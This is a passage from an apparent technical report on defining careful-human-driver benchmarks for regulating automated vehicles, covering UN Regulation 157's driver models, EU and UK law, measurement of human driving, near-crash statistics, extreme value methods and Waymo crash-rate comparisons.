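Suppose the lorry in the example is 18 metres ahead when it crosses the 0.375-metre line. The model driver closes the gap by 11.5 metres before braking and needs another 9.5 metres to match the lorry's speed, for a total of 21 metres. Because the model driver hits the lorry, the self-driving car's crash counts as unpreventable, even though a human who responds after one second and brakes hard would have avoided it.

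The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both vehicles and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation is merely uncomfortable and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. It makes up for its gentler braking by starting earlier. Neither model can steer to avoid a crash.

Neither model responds to indicator lights or horns. The first reacts to where the other vehicle is, and the second to where it seems to be going. A car that can't see indicator lights could therefore match both models perfectly, and the comparison wouldn't show that it misses them. To justify a sensor by comparison with a human, the regulator needs a reference driver who uses what the sensor would detect.

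### Europe, Britain and the wider UN rules

For fully driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) forbids "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall level of risk than a manually driven vehicle has in comparable services and situations. This definition compares average risk and doesn't require the manual driver to be careful. But the vehicle must also cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its operational design domain, and the examples of critical conditions include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras.

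The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, and the state of the art. These can lead to different standards, because accident data include drunk drivers. The wording cited here is from 2022, and the Commission amended the rule in March 2026. According to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, the amendment changed several definitions to match the UN's.

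Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two standards. It requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. British law already defines careless driving as driving that falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. That standard describes how people ought to drive, so it isn't lowered by including drunk drivers, as an average of all drivers would be.

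UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving in general, not just lane keeping. UN News (2026) reported in June that it requires a car to match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation can't be in force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after its report. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. The US and others are working with a parallel document, the Global Technical Regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory would have to start its own process to bring it into national law.

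According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both documents rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. The choice of reference driver is also open. Proposed wording for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, whether by comparing the car with a reference driver, checking its behaviour, or both, and authorities would not presume that any one approach is better. The UN could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

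This flexibility is sensible for a regulation that must cover buses in one country and taxis in another, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to choose a slow reference driver. In the lorry example, changing the human's response time from one second to two turns a failure into a pass, so authorities will need to check the justification for the chosen response time as closely as the test results.

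### Fixed delays and surprise

Drivers don't respond to every cut-in after the same delay, although a fixed delay is easy to write into a regulation. They respond sooner when a vehicle swerves than when it drifts. In some newer models, the driver therefore starts to respond when the scene stops matching what they expected.

Information theory measures surprise as −ln p, where p is the probability the driver had given to what they now see. An event with a 10% chance scores 2.3, and one with a 1% chance scores 4.6. In a simplified model, the driver brakes once accumulated surprise reaches 6. If a drifting lorry adds 4 units a second, the driver responds after 1.5 seconds, and if a swerving lorry adds 12, after half a second. A fixed delay of 1.15 seconds would make the driver respond too early to the drifting lorry and too late to the swerving one.

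Waymo's researchers published a model of this kind in 2022 and fitted it to real crashes and near-crashes. They use it to represent a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict (NIEON). In Waymo's simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, this driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Few people are so attentive all day, so NIEON is a harder standard to meet than the average driver. But Waymo built both the car and the benchmark, and a car that prevents more collisions overall could still fail to prevent some that the model driver would avoid.

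A surprise model can also make the reference driver too slow if it lacks information that a human driver would have. For example, a lorry's indicator light warns other drivers before the lorry moves. A model that receives only positions and speeds misses this warning, so it starts accumulating evidence later than a person who saw the light and predicts a slower response.

### Testing the models against real near-crashes

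Olleja and colleagues tested both of Regulation 157's models against people who had narrowly avoided a crash. The events came from SHRP2, a study that used cameras and a front radar in each vehicle to record the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. The database held 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 usable near-crashes and kept 51, excluding, among other cases, those with distracted drivers, drivers who steered instead of braking, or very slow traffic. Problems with the video and the timing reduced these to 38.

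The researchers reconstructed the other vehicle's path by hand from the video. They then removed the human's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over at the point where it would brake. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | First model (fixed delay) | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
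| Typical (median) timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three situations that ordinary people had survived. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, and the model still responded only after its full delay. In the lorry example, if the model driver braked half a second sooner, it would need 16 metres instead of 21 and would miss the lorry.

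The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, an earlier study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, applied both models to everyday German motorway driving. Olleja and colleagues report that in that study the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. A reference driver that brakes at every small sideways movement can set an unfairly strict standard, because it may avoid a sudden cut-in only by having already slowed for an earlier, harmless movement that a careful person would have ignored.

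Three crashes in 24 dangerous events is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also favours the humans on this measure because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but this can't have made much difference, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and most events entered the study because of harsh braking, which people who anticipate trouble seldom need. Olleja and colleagues therefore think their sample represents average or worse drivers better than it represents careful ones. If so, a careful driver would respond even earlier than these people did, and the first model is further from the legal standard than the half-second suggests.

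### Asking experts, or learning from millions of drivers

Another approach is to ask professionals what competent driving looks like. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a proposal by Tejada and colleagues in which expert assessors record their opinions of a person's driving during a session. Engineers turn these opinions into acceptable ranges for measurable quantities, such as the distance to the car in front. A driver counts as competent while every relevant quantity stays within its range.

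So far, Tejada and colleagues have shown that this method can work for keeping a distance on a motorway. Covering other scenarios and the driving cultures of different countries would take far more sessions. The method separates good driving from common driving, because an assessor can mark down a habit that most people share. But assessors judge behaviour instead of outcomes, and in ordinary traffic they will rarely see an emergency.

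Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose learning the reference driver from data. They have collected over 7.5 million trajectories of road users from drone video and want to train a "driver foundation model" on them. Given a scene, the model would produce a path a human might take and a range for quantities such as braking. A developer could then check whether a car falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of human behaviour. The model would also cover comfort, travel time and energy use. Nobody has yet built or tested it.

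The proposed model's great strength would be its coverage, since the recordings include junctions, roundabouts and icy roads that Regulation 157's models don't handle. But a range that contains 90% of drivers reflects how people actually drive, including tailgating where that is normal. Someone would still have to decide which trajectories the model should learn from for it to represent a careful driver. According to the proposal, the model could also identify the cues people respond to and so help engineers choose sensors. But drone video can't reveal the influence of cues it doesn't record, such as horns and indicator lights.

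### Safer overall and worse somewhere

The hardest dispute concerns a car that crashes less than people do overall but more often in one kind of encounter. One common standard, which Op den Camp and de Gelder call a positive risk balance, would allow it. Under this standard, a car must cause less injury and death than a modern human-driven vehicle. The total risk is a sum over scenarios s:

risk = Σ P(s) × P(crash in s) × harm from the crash

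A large improvement in common scenarios can therefore make up for a failure in a rare one. Olleja and colleagues take the stricter view that an automated car should never crash in a situation where a valid model of a competent and careful driver would avoid crashing.

The hypothetical car without a microphone shows how the two standards differ. The table adds a careful driver, assumed to crash half as often as the average driver in every scenario. Rates are again per million encounters.

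| Scenario | Average driver | Careful driver | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Crossing a junction | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Merging in heavy rain | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Crossing a junction as a hidden ambulance approaches | 200 | 100 | 5,200 |
| All encounters, weighted by frequency | 22.1 | 11.1 | 17.4 |

Supporters of the overall standard can point to the bottom row, where the car has 4.7 fewer crashes than the average driver, and to the harm a delay would cause. They can add that the car would seldom replace a careful driver. It may also be impossible for a car to outperform human drivers in every scenario at once. A car that leaves more room does better when the vehicle ahead brakes, but other drivers are more likely to cut into the space. A car that brakes at the first sign of a cut-in is more likely to be hit by a van following too closely.

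One argument for judging each scenario separately is that the gains here go mostly to people in ordinary traffic, while ambulance crews and their patients are worse off. Another is that the same software drives every car in the fleet, so the failure will recur wherever the situation does. The overall figure also depends on where the car drives. If hidden ambulances made up 0.2% of encounters instead of 0.1%, and ordinary following made up correspondingly less, the car would go from 4.7 fewer crashes than the average driver to 0.3 more, even though its software was the same.

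The choice of human driver also affects which sensors a car appears to need. The car does worse than the average driver only near ambulances, so a microphone might be enough. It does worse than the careful driver in heavy rain as well. Even if a microphone reduced its ambulance crashes to the careful driver's level, the car would still have 1.3 more crashes per million encounters overall than that driver, and the manufacturer might need radar or a lower speed in the rain.

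The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether allowing the car on the road reduces harm, provided the average is taken over the people and vehicles the car would replace. The careful driver is a better guide to which remaining failures the manufacturer should have to fix. Britain's Act includes both aims, and a regulator could apply both by licensing this car only for roads away from hospitals until it has a microphone. A test of individual scenarios would need some tolerance, because a long enough list will always include a few in which the car is slightly worse. The gap of 5,100 crashes per million encounters with ambulances is far beyond any reasonable tolerance, but a gap of two per million at mini-roundabouts would be a poor reason to keep the car off the road.

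## What must be measured about human drivers

The careful driver who brakes for the lorry at 8 m/s² after one second is hypothetical. Replacing that driver with a real standard requires measuring human drivers, and the bounds on the performance gap determine what to measure.

| What to measure | What the bounds use it for | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| How often drivers take each action in the same sensed situation | The chance of guessing the human's action wrong | A guarantee that the car stays within a permitted gap |
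| What drivers saw, heard and attended to | The information the car lacks | A claim that a car needs a sensor to match people |
| Errors in the recording sensors | Recovering the driver's rule from noisy data | Whether a policy trained with one set of sensors suits another |
| Outcomes, including near-crashes | The human's average result after each action | A rule that the car crash no more often than people |
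| Differences between drivers | Turning a gap to the demonstrators into a gap to the reference driver | A "careful and competent driver" standard |
| Behaviour in rare emergencies | Tail gaps and maximum gaps | Any limit on the gap in the worst conditions |

No two moments on a road are identical, so the first row depends on which situations are counted as the same. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) treats two motorway scenes as equivalent if the cars' paths stay within two feet of each other for two seconds and the surrounding traffic is similar. A stricter rule would leave few scenes to compare. Loosening it would group different situations together, which would make drivers look less predictable than they are.

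The recent past may belong in the definition too. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) gives an example in which the driver's choices depend on earlier events and the reward depends on whether the road is slippery. The driver always scores 1, while a learner that uses only the present situation scores 0.5. Giving the learner the previous situation and action as well raises its score to 1.

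### Knowledge or chance

Suppose a drone films 1,000 cars passing a parked bus. Of these, 300 slow down, 700 don't, and nobody crashes. The drivers who slowed may have seen a child's feet under the bus, or nobody may have seen anything and drivers may vary from one pass to the next. If a child stands behind the bus in 30% of passes but steps out only once in 10,000 of those, the film will usually look the same in both cases.

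A car that can't see under the bus and copies the filmed drivers will slow at random in 30% of passes. If the drivers slowed because they saw a child's feet under the bus, the car will pass 70% of the hidden children at full speed, which the drivers never did. If the drivers slowed at random too, the car is exactly as safe as they were. The bound counts all of the variation in the drivers' behavior as knowledge, so the lowest upper limit on the gap that anyone can guarantee from the film is about 0.3 in both cases.

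Researchers can find out how much of the variation comes from knowledge by rebuilding the scene in a driving simulator and showing the feet in only some passes. The cases in all three rows below would produce the same 30% on the road.

| | Slow when the feet are visible | Slow when they are hidden | Wrong guesses by a car that sees the feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All knowledge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All chance | 30% | 30% | 30% |
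| Some of each | 72% | 12% | 17% |

In the last row, seeing the feet reduces the bound from about 0.30 to 0.17. The simulator keeps the rest of the scene the same, so nothing else in it can explain the remaining variation, but lasting differences between people could. The 12% might mean that 12 in every 100 drivers always slow for a parked bus, or that every driver slows about one time in eight. Repeating the pass with the same drivers would distinguish the two. If some people always slow, a careful reference driver may be one of them.

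With the usual statistical settings (a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power), about a dozen passes per condition are enough to detect a difference between 72% and 12%. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,300 per condition.

### What drivers look at and hear

Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tested on real roads in Delft whether eye tracking can show what a driver knew. Thirteen men, all staff or students, made 91 left turns in a car that tracked their gaze and the surrounding road users. After each turn, they parked and picked out the road users they had just met from photographs that included decoys.

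The drivers had looked within two degrees of 72.8% of the road users that mattered for the turn, but they recognised only 36.1% of them a minute later. Their gaze helped predict which road users were relevant, but not which ones they would recognise. They also recognised 18% of the road users that had never come within ten degrees of their gaze.

Treating every road user a driver looked at as known would therefore give a figure about twice as high as counting only those the driver recognised. The recognition figure is probably too low, since people forget, and the drivers rated the task as very difficult. Drivers can also forget what they saw before they finish the turn. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* investigates whether failures of short-term memory help to explain crashes at junctions. After eight participants in one of its experiments failed to report a motorcycle, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking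 glasses in the next experiment to test whether people look directly at the vehicles they fail to report.

Sound is harder to measure. A microphone in the cabin would show whether a horn or siren reached the driver. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, note that soundproofing in modern cars can delay the detection of sirens, and that people find sirens hard to locate and often overestimate how far away they are. A microphone on the outside of a self-driving car might detect an ambulance before a person in a closed car could. A regulator who only wants self-driving cars to match human drivers therefore needs to know how much of a siren those drivers hear.

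Studies of everyday driving often lack data on what drivers hear. *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, for example, lists accelerometers, GPS, a forward radar and four cameras, but no microphone. Even a good cabin recording would not show whether the driver noticed a sound. Stapel and colleagues say that measuring brain activity can track attention to sounds, but not reliably enough to detect single events.

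### Giving and withholding a cue

Weibull and colleagues used a simulator to control what drivers knew. Their 110 participants drove on a busy three-lane motorway, and an ambulance or police car came up behind them at 165 km/h up to three times. Some drivers received a spoken or written warning 15 seconds before it was due to pass, and a control group did not. Warned drivers took an average of 17.5 seconds to move over after the emergency vehicle came into view, compared with 21.1 seconds for the control group.

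This is good evidence that the warning changed behaviour, because the researchers decided who received it. The evidence comes from only about 35 drivers, since the other groups also received false alarms. The times within each group had a standard deviation of about five seconds, more than the difference between the groups, so most of the variation must have had some other source, such as how often people checked their mirrors. The experiment did not measure the value of the siren, because every driver heard one. Researchers would have to switch the siren off for some drivers to learn what a microphone would need to replace.

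Repeated exposure has a drawback because drivers learn from it. Across both groups, the average time to move over fell from 22.4 seconds at the first emergency vehicle to 18.9 at the second and 17.1 at the third. When a driver moves over five seconds sooner on the third occasion, the change reflects learning rather than chance variation. False alarms slowed drivers down, and at the third event those who had received at least one took 18.3 seconds, compared with 14.2 for those who had received only true warnings.

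One remedy is to vary the order. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes a follow-up in which 80 drivers each received one false alert and two true ones, with the false alert either first or second. Another remedy is to test many drivers once and a few drivers repeatedly, then use the first group's results to correct for what the second group has learned.

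Weibull and colleagues also compared drivers aged 18 to 23 with experienced drivers aged 40 to 61 and found almost no difference (19.4 seconds against 19.1). At least in this task, a regulator couldn't use years of experience to identify the better drivers.

### What each kind of recording leaves out

Simulators are artificial, so researchers also need recordings of real traffic. No single source covers everything in the list.

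| | Drone film | Instrumented cars | Telematics | Crash reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding traffic | Every vehicle in view | Mainly what is ahead | None | Estimated afterwards |
| Where the driver looked | No | Roughly, from video of the face | No | Seldom |
| The same driver on many occasions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Near-crashes | Very few | Yes | Hard braking, without the reason | No |
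| Crashes | Almost none | Some | Some, without the traffic | Yes |

Drones disturb drivers less than other recording methods do. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) point out that people may mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras, and may drive differently around a test car covered in equipment. Their own drone recordings of German motorways, the highD data, contain 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres of driving. But the drone covered only about 420 metres of road at a time, so a typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds and can't be recognised if it returns. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. The data therefore can't show how a person's driving varies from day to day, or how anyone drives in rain or at night.

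Ruan and Di add that highD doesn't properly record brake lights or indicators. Each pixel covers about ten centimetres of road, which is roughly the size of an indicator lamp. They argue that engineers need more sensors when recording demonstrators.

A drone can also record road users whom the driver can't see. If a lorry hides a cyclist from the driver but not from the drone, an analyst might conclude that the driver saw the cyclist and didn't care. Researchers can partly correct for this by working out what was visible from the driver's seat, as *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology* does for crashes and near-crashes.

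Small errors in measuring a vehicle's position can have large effects. The first driver model in UN Regulation 157 begins to respond when another vehicle is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. If a lorry drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, a position error of ten centimetres, about the accuracy of highD, shifts the start of the response by 0.2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by two metres in that time, which is more than the 1.75 metres by which the careful driver missed the lorry.

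Sensor errors can also mislead a policy when the production car's sensors differ from those used for the recordings. Suppose a policy learns from recordings in which a detector wrongly reports an indicator light 5% of the time. As before, the light is really on in 68% of the encounters with an "on" reading, so the policy brakes in 68% of them. If the production car's detector wrongly reports a light 20% of the time, the light is on in only 35% of those encounters, but the policy still brakes in 68%. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, prove that such a bias can persist however much data there is. In one of their examples, a driver judges the road's grip, but the recordings contain only indirect signs of it, such as wheel slip. They propose a correction, which they tested on hospital records rather than driving. For cars, the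 practical lesson is to measure the error rates of both the recording sensors and the production sensors.

Studies using instrumented cars record the same people's driving for months. SHRP 2, the American study that supplied the near-crashes for the test of the UN's driver models, covers 5.5 million trips by 3,542 drivers and includes video of the driver's face and records of phone use. *Effect of Using Mobile Phones on Driver's Control Behavior* uses a Shanghai study of a much narrower group, with more than 750,000 kilometres of driving by only 60 people, all aged 35 to 50 with over five years' experience.

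Telematics is cheaper because it needs only a GPS receiver and a connection to the car's diagnostic port. Insurers collect similar data to set premiums. *Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers (LongROAD)* describes two studies of this kind, with 2,990 and 1,230 older drivers. The data are enough to compare how harshly people brake, but they can't show why a driver braked hard at a junction, such as whether a child ran out or the driver was looking at a phone.

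Crash reconstructions cover the worst outcomes but omit the many encounters in which the same behaviour did no harm. If 50 drivers crashed after looking away for three seconds, nobody can tell from those crashes alone whether such a glance leads to a crash one time in 10 or one time in 10,000.

Driver models can fill gaps in the data on human drivers, but they need checking. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) simulates drivers who are still looking away five seconds before a collision, with braking settings taken from 13 real events. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted another model to 3,279 real lane changes. When placed in the same situations, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them, although the human drivers had not.

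### Counting near-crashes

Crashes are so rare that researchers usually count near-crashes as well. *Crashing Left vs. Right* describes a near-crash in SHRP 2 as an event in which someone had to make a rapid, unplanned manoeuvre to avoid a crash. This definition excludes both careful drivers who slowed gently in time and drivers who noticed nothing but were lucky, so most of the drivers it includes noticed the danger late.

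The number of near-crashes for each crash also varies enormously between studies.

| Study | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | 2,272 | 1,465 | 1.6 |
| 100-car study, complete records | 760 | 68 | 11 |
| 30-day driving test | 3,374 | 1 | 3,374 |

*Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* gives the figures for the 100-car study, an earlier American project, and *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) gives those for the 30-day test. The figures differ more than human drivers can, because the studies define events differently. SHRP 2 counts any contact, or even a single tyre leaving the road, as a crash, while the 30-day test identified near-crashes from unusual vehicle movements. A regulator therefore can't estimate crashes by multiplying the number of near-crashes by a standard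 factor.

Near-crashes may also differ in kind from crashes. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, compared the two using cases from the 100-car study in which the driver hit or nearly hit the vehicle in front, and found a severe discrepancy with both of their methods. One possible reason is that drivers in near-crashes looked up in time and those in crashes did not. If so, how people brake in near-crashes reveals little about crashes, in which they may not have braked at all.

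### One in 100 million

Cheng and colleagues argue that models learned from human driving are least reliable where safety depends on them most. If a self-driving car plans ten seconds ahead and each plan has probability δ of being unsafe, a δ of 0.001 would mean a failure about every three hours. That was the strictest level they found in most earlier work. They estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below one in ten million, and conclude that self-driving cars should aim for one in 100 million, or one failure in about 32 years of non-stop driving.

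To plan safely, an automated car needs predictions of where other drivers might go, including very unlikely places. Cheng and colleagues used the highD dataset to test how well several kinds of model make these predictions. Each model predicted a region around a car's likely path that the car should leave with probability δ, and the researchers counted how often real cars left it. They made the test easy by using only scenes with close matches in the training data, giving the models each driver's target lane, and scoring only the first two seconds of each prediction.

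A model that assumed a bell curve was reasonably accurate down to a δ of about 0.01. Below that, the errors grew quickly, and combining several bell curves didn't help. People occasionally swerve, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary driving misestimates how often. Widening the region doesn't solve this, because at a δ of about one in ten million it already spread into the neighbouring lanes, leaving little room to drive alongside.

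Another method, quantile regression, assumes no particular curve and draws the smallest region that contains the required share of the recorded paths. It did better for common events but had too little data for rare ones. The data it needed grew in proportion to 1/δ, and extending this trend to a δ of one in 100 million gives trillions of kilometres of driving. Americans drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. A theoretical lower limit on the data needed grows at least as fast, so a better network wouldn't solve the problem.

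Simple arithmetic shows why. If an event has probability p in each scene, the chance of missing it in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this chance below 5% requires

n ≥ 3/p

| Data | Ten-second scenes | Rarest event likely to appear at least once |
|---|---|---|
| highD | about 110,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100-car study (43,000 hours) | about 15 million | 2 in 10 million |
| Needed | 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

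The last row amounts to about 830,000 hours of driving just to see the event once. After k events, the margin of error on a rate is roughly 2/√k of its value, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 events, or 28 million hours. These figures pool every kind of scene, so if the regulator cares about a situation that makes up 0.1% of driving, the hours required are a thousand times larger.

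Hours driven by the same person aren't independent. Suppose one driver in 1,000 freezes in an emergency. The 102 drivers in the 100-car study would have had a 10% chance of including at least one such driver, however long they drove, while the 3,542 in SHRP 2 would have had a 97% chance.

The target may be stricter than necessary, because leaving the predicted region doesn't always lead to a crash. If only one departure in 1,000 led to a crash, a δ of one in 100,000 would be enough. That is still ten times stricter than the one in 10,000 that Cheng and colleagues reached using another method and 40,000 recorded paths.

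They suggest relying partly on rules that people follow, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up. This would reduce what the car has to learn, but someone would still need to measure how often people break those rules, and such violations are also rare.

Researchers can collect enough attempts more easily by staging the emergency. To show with 95% confidence that a careful driver fails to avoid a certain cut-in at most 1% of the time, they need 299 attempts without a failure. A simulator can provide those in weeks, whereas the test of the UN's driver models had 38 usable cut-ins from two years of recordings. But staged results are only as accurate as the simulator, and drivers who expect an emergency are more alert than usual.

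### Extrapolating from close calls

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the rate of events that the data don't contain. Engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure would have to withstand over a long period. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, explains how it applies to driving. The method needs a measure X of how close each encounter came to a crash, such as the braking required to avoid it divided by the braking available. When X reaches 1, the driver can no longer avoid the crash by braking. Researchers keep only the peaks above a high threshold u and fit a curve to them:

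P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly close calls become rarer as severity increases, and ξ sets the shape of the far end of the curve. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose that 10,000 hours of driving contain 200 peaks above u = 0.5 and no crashes, and that σ = 0.05. The predicted number of crashes per 10,000 hours is then 200 times the probability that a peak above u reaches 1.

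| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | None, ever |
| 0 | One in 1.1 million hours |
| 0.1 | One in 51,000 hours |

With 200 peaks, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish these three answers reliably. The method can estimate a crash rate from driving without crashes, but the estimate can have a very wide margin of error.

Extreme value theory gives better estimates of collision frequency when it uses a good measure of closeness to a crash. Åsljung found that measures based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable gave the most credible results. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* reports estimates for rear-end collisions, from a 250,000-kilometre field test, that were reasonable compared with crash statistics. This is encouraging, though it covers only one type of crash. Betschinske, Schrimpf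 and colleagues (2025) reviewed the method and other ways to reduce test driving in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They consider it very promising but found no established criteria for choosing the measure and no method that could fully replace driving on real roads.

The extrapolation also assumes that the most severe events continue the pattern of the less severe ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as an implicit assumption that the process is smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. This may be reasonable for glances away from the road, since a four-second glance is much like a three-second one, but it is less reasonable for a driver who has fallen asleep. *PRISMA* (2023) adds that the fitted curve doesn't account for changes in how drivers behave. If people come to expect self-driving cars to give way and start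 cutting in more sharply, close calls recorded before that change will no longer predict crashes after it.

### Privacy and access

The measurements that best distinguish a driver's knowledge from chance are also the most intrusive. Krajewski and colleagues point out that nobody can identify a driver from a drone at 100 metres. Recordings from inside a car, however, reveal where a person goes and when, and eye tracking and cabin audio also record what the driver looks at and says. Passengers and people who borrow the car may not have agreed to any of this. In the study of older drivers' eyesight, the researchers deleted every trip on which someone other than the participant was driving. This protects people's privacy, but it may also remove a household's riskiest driver from the data.

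Access is restricted even when the drivers have consented. Krajewski and colleagues note that SHRP 2 and a European study of 35 million kilometres are not freely available. Companies hold other large collections, such as NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of training data, which is nearly twice the length of the 100-car study. These recordings are commercially valuable and could be used against their owners in court, so companies have reasons to keep them private. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines the barriers to sharing such data and ways to encourage it.

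For most of the list, a regulator could ask each company for counts instead of recordings: how many times drivers met a given situation, how often they took each action, and how each encounter ended. An independent auditor could check a sample of the video on the company's own computers. The regulator would have to define the situations, and what counts as a near-crash, before the counting started. To learn what drivers saw and heard, it would do better to pay for simulator studies with volunteers, because a company's recordings may not contain that information.

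## Checking the gap with tests and crash records

Once a regulator knows how people drive, it can check a self-driving car against them in two main ways. It can count the car's crashes on public roads, or it can stage dangerous encounters and observe how the car responds. Road records include hazards nobody planned for, but very few examples of any rare event. A test track or simulator can repeat a rare event hundreds of times, but only if someone has thought to test it.

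### Comparing like with like

The usual measure is crashes per million miles, but the main difficulty is that human drivers and companies report different things. American drivers generally must report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit. Companies with self-driving cars report under a federal rule, the Standing General Order, which until June 2025 covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park.

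Raw counts therefore make the cars look much worse than they are. Researchers have several ways to correct for this:

- Add the crashes that people didn't report. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, dividing the police figure by 0.68 raises it by almost half.
- Count only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that set off an airbag. This leaves fewer crashes to compare.
- Read the companies' descriptions and drop the incidents that a person wouldn't have reported.
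- Use insurance claims instead of police reports.

The human rate also has to come from similar driving. Waymo uses human crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for people are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is slightly harsh on a taxi fleet that is busy then.

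Another mistake, comparing crashed vehicles with crashes, can nearly double the apparent risk. When two cars collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3.

### The insurance institute's study

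Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out the institute's comparison, *Rise of the machines*, by reading the companies' reports. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those with a person driving, and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

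Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, not counting motorways. The rates below are per million miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
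| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60% and 75%. For crashes that injured someone, the rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 compared with 1.49.

The Austin figure means little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police, and the injury figures support this. In San Francisco, 53% of the human crashes on record injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco are never recorded. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 76% below the human rate in San Francisco and 81% below it in Phoenix, so most of the difference between the cities disappears when only injury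 crashes are counted.

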